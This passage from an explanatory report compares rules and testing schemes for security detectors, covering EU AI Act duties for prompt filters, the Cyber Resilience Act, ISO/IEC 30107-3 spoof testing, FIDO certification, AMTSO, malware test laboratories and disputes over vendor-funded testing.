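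In some of the Commission's examples, the camera's position determines whether a system is high-risk. A system that compares faces from ceiling cameras with a database after an incident at a stadium is high-risk, but one that uses a camera at the entrance to identify banned fans is not, because people have to step in front of it. The same model could be used for both with the same error rates, and the high-risk rules would not protect a fan turned away by mistake. An audit's scope should therefore depend on the harm from errors as well as the legal category.

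### The amended timetable and a new duty for prompt filters

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For a detector that is retrained every month, the exemption may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

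Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one officially recognised by the EU, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, found only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The accuracy and robustness requirements therefore have no officially recognised test.

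Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator can stay on sale if its provider has adequate safeguards, which may include prompt filters and content classifiers. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking into account foreseeable attempts to circumvent them.

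This is unusually close to a legal demand for evidence that a security classifier works, including against people trying to evade it, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". A provider would be wise to keep dated results from attack tests, including how many attempts were made and how many succeeded.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software with digital functions. It classifies several kinds of detector as "important" products, which face stricter checks than ordinary software.

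| Product | Class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | Important, class I | The maker, if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards; otherwise usually an outside body |
| Systems that collect and analyse security logs | Important, class I | The same |
| Intrusion detection and prevention systems | Important, class II | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |

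Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. It covers online processing that a product needs in order to work, such as the cloud part of an antivirus program. A mail filter sold only as an online service may fall outside the Act.

The essential requirements cover the security of the product itself and do not set a detection rate. Makers must deliver the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect its data, limit its attack surface, and supply security updates. These duties are valuable because antivirus software runs with extensive privileges, and a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the computer.

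The European standards body ETSI has been drafting standards for these product types. They are meant to support the Act's essential requirements, so they need not include error-rate measurements. A standard might include a functional check with a known test file such as EICAR, but that would show little about detection. A CE mark on a detector is not evidence about detection unless the assessment report contains counts of threats and misses.

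Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The provider still has to show the system's accuracy separately.

Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. Makers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A weakness in a model could plausibly count, since CERT/CC published the Cylance bypass as a vulnerability and the Act's definition covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An ordinary missed file probably does not qualify, because makers would otherwise have to file reports constantly. An auditor should ask which model failures the vendor would report and who decides.

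### Spoof detection and ISO/IEC 30107-3

Biometric spoof detectors have a test method that measures the model's errors directly. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test them against spoofs, which it calls "presentation attacks". It uses two main error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one type of spoof that the detector accepts as genuine.
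- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks.

APCER is 100% minus the detection rate for one type of attack, and BPCER is the false alarm rate. The tester needs to report both at the same threshold, because a detector that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero.

Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of spoof. The invented results below show why.

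| Spoof | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a phone | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Silicone mask | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| All together | 750 | 33 | 4.4% |

An attacker who can make a mask has a 20% chance of success per attempt, so the 4.4% average understates the risk from that attacker. Zero successes with photos shows only that the success rate is below about 1%, and even that assumes the 300 attempts were independent. In practice, testers reuse the same few faces and photos.

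The standard describes how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so other organisations supply one. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, certifies biometric components after tests by laboratories it has accredited. The first version of its requirements allowed at most 20% of attacks to succeed for each type of spoof, a limit FIDO has since tightened. That version also allowed the system to accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts and reject the right person at most 3 times in 100.

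FIDO's spoof limit applies to the detector and the face or fingerprint matcher together, so an attack succeeds only if the spoof passes as live and matches the enrolled user. The combined rate is the better measure for a buyer, though a system with a weak spoof detector can pass if its matcher is strict. A 20% limit still lets a thief in 67% of the time if the phone allows five attempts and each has an independent 20% chance of success.

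A laboratory can also hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. This is more relevant to a detector than a management-system certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, because accreditors check whether the laboratory can carry out the test. Some laboratories, such as iBeta in the US, offer numbered levels of spoof test. The levels reflect how much time, money and skill the testers put into each spoof, but the laboratory sets them, not ISO. "ISO 30107-3 Level 2" on a brochure therefore means little unless the buyer knows which laboratory defined the level.

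These tests have two important gaps. First, they cover only attacks made in front of the sensor. An attacker can bypass the sensor by using a virtual camera to feed a deepfake video straight into a bank's app. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers such injection attacks, so a remote identity check needs both kinds of test. Second, as with any attack test, a pass applies only to the version tested and the spoofs in use at the time.

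### The AMTSO standard for malware tests

Several independent laboratories test commercial anti-malware products, including AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and SE Labs in the UK. Vendors have long accused testers of using bad samples or wrong settings, and testers have accused vendors of trying to control the results. In 2008 vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), partly to settle such disputes.

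AMTSO's testing standard covers how the parties to a test behave. A tester that follows it announces the test, publishes a plan, notifies the vendors whose products it will include, and gives them a chance to check the configuration and dispute results. The tester also discloses how it funds the test. AMTSO then reviews whether the tester followed the standard and publishes its finding.

The standard does not prescribe the samples or a minimum detection rate. One compliant test could use 10,000 common files and another could use 50 new attacks. An AMTSO compliance mark is therefore evidence of a fair procedure, but the buyer has to read the method to find out what the tester measured.

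### What product test laboratories measure

The main tests run the whole product on a real or virtual computer. In a typical "real-world" test, the tester visits live malicious web pages or opens malicious attachments and records whether the product stops the attack at any point. The product may block the web address, recognise the file, or stop the program once it starts to behave suspiciously. Testers also run harmless software and visit ordinary websites to count false alarms, and many measure how much the product slows the computer.

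That is close to what a customer experiences, but an auditor assessing the machine-learning model inside needs a separate test with the other layers switched off.

Some schemes have explicit pass marks. To earn Virus Bulletin's VB100 certificate, a product must detect at least 99.5% of a set of recent malware and flag no more than 0.01% of a large set of harmless files. This is close to a usable audit criterion because it specifies the test files and both rates. However, the test uses fairly common malware that nobody has altered to evade the particular product.

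Products with scores near the top are hard to rank. If product A blocks 398 of 400 attacks and product B blocks 395 of the same 400, the difference could easily be due to chance, so ranking them on that result would be a mistake. Awards that group products into broad bands are more sensible, as long as buyers do not assume that products just either side of a boundary really differ.

Most laboratories repeat their tests several times a year with new malware, and the results are the closest thing to a public record of drift. AV-TEST publishes results every two months. Vendors update their products throughout, so a steady score shows that the updates are keeping up with new malware, not that the model would stay accurate without them. Some laboratories also imitate a full intrusion, from the first email to the theft of data. Their methods are realistic, but testers rarely run thousands of queries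 to tune an attack to one model.

### Vendor funding and licence terms

Vendors pay for much of this testing through entry fees, private tests, or licences to use a logo in advertising. Their funding affects which tests exist and which results the public sees. A vendor that expects a poor score can stay out of a test, or commission private tests and publish the best result. The funding does not make the results false, since a laboratory that sold good scores would lose its value to vendors as soon as people found out.

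Picking the best result can raise a score considerably. If a product with a true detection rate of 97% takes five tests of 100 independent samples each, the best of the five scores will average about 98.8%. A buyer should ask for every test the vendor took part in over the past two years, including unpublished ones.

Vendors can also tune the product they submit for testing. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly withdrew their awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 after finding that the versions it submitted used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. The versions for most of Qihoo's customers had that engine switched off by default, so the scores applied to a configuration that few customers used. Testers can reduce this risk by buying the product anonymously, and an auditor can compare its settings and file hashes with those on customers' machines.

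Some vendors' licence terms forbid customers to publish test results or to let others test the product without permission. In 2017 CrowdStrike sued the American test company NSS Labs, alleging among other things that NSS had obtained its software improperly and in breach of such terms. A court refused to block publication of the results. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS said that its test had been incomplete, the product improperly configured, and the results inaccurate.

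The case supports both sides to some extent. CrowdStrike's complaint about the configuration was legitimate, and a vendor check before the test might have resolved it. But a vendor that can veto tests can also suppress accurate results. In 2018 NSS sued AMTSO and several vendors, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing, and it dropped the suit the following year.

A buyer can deal with much of this in the contract, which should include the right to test the product, to have an outside auditor test it, and to share the results with regulators and other customers. These rights are much easier to get before signing than after a dispute has started.

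### Rules and schemes compared

| Rule or scheme | Binding? | Who tests | Detection | Attacks | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | Bank's validators or outside experts | Outcomes analysis, no pass mark | Not mentioned | Ongoing monitoring |
| New York Part 504 | Yes, for firms the state regulates | The firm or its consultants | Tests before and after launch, no pass mark | Not mentioned | Continuing review of rules and thresholds |
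| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider, sometimes an outside body | Provider declares accuracy | Measures against poisoning and evasion | Monitoring after sale |
| AI Act, safeguards on image generators | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Provider | Safeguards must demonstrably work, no set rate | Foreseeable circumvention | Correction of reported misuse |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Maker or outside body, depending on class | No rate required | Attacks on the product itself | Security updates, not detection over time |
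| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | No | Usually a specialist laboratory | Both error rates, no pass mark | Physical spoofs at the sensor | Only if someone repeats the test |
| FIDO biometric certification | No | Laboratories accredited by FIDO | Yes, with pass marks | Physical spoofs, with a pass mark | Only if someone repeats the test |
| AMTSO standard | No | AMTSO reviews the tester's conduct | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Left to the tester |
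| Malware test laboratories | No | Independent laboratories, often with vendor funding | Yes, for the whole product | Some imitate intrusions, few tune attacks to the model | Repeated tests of the updated product |
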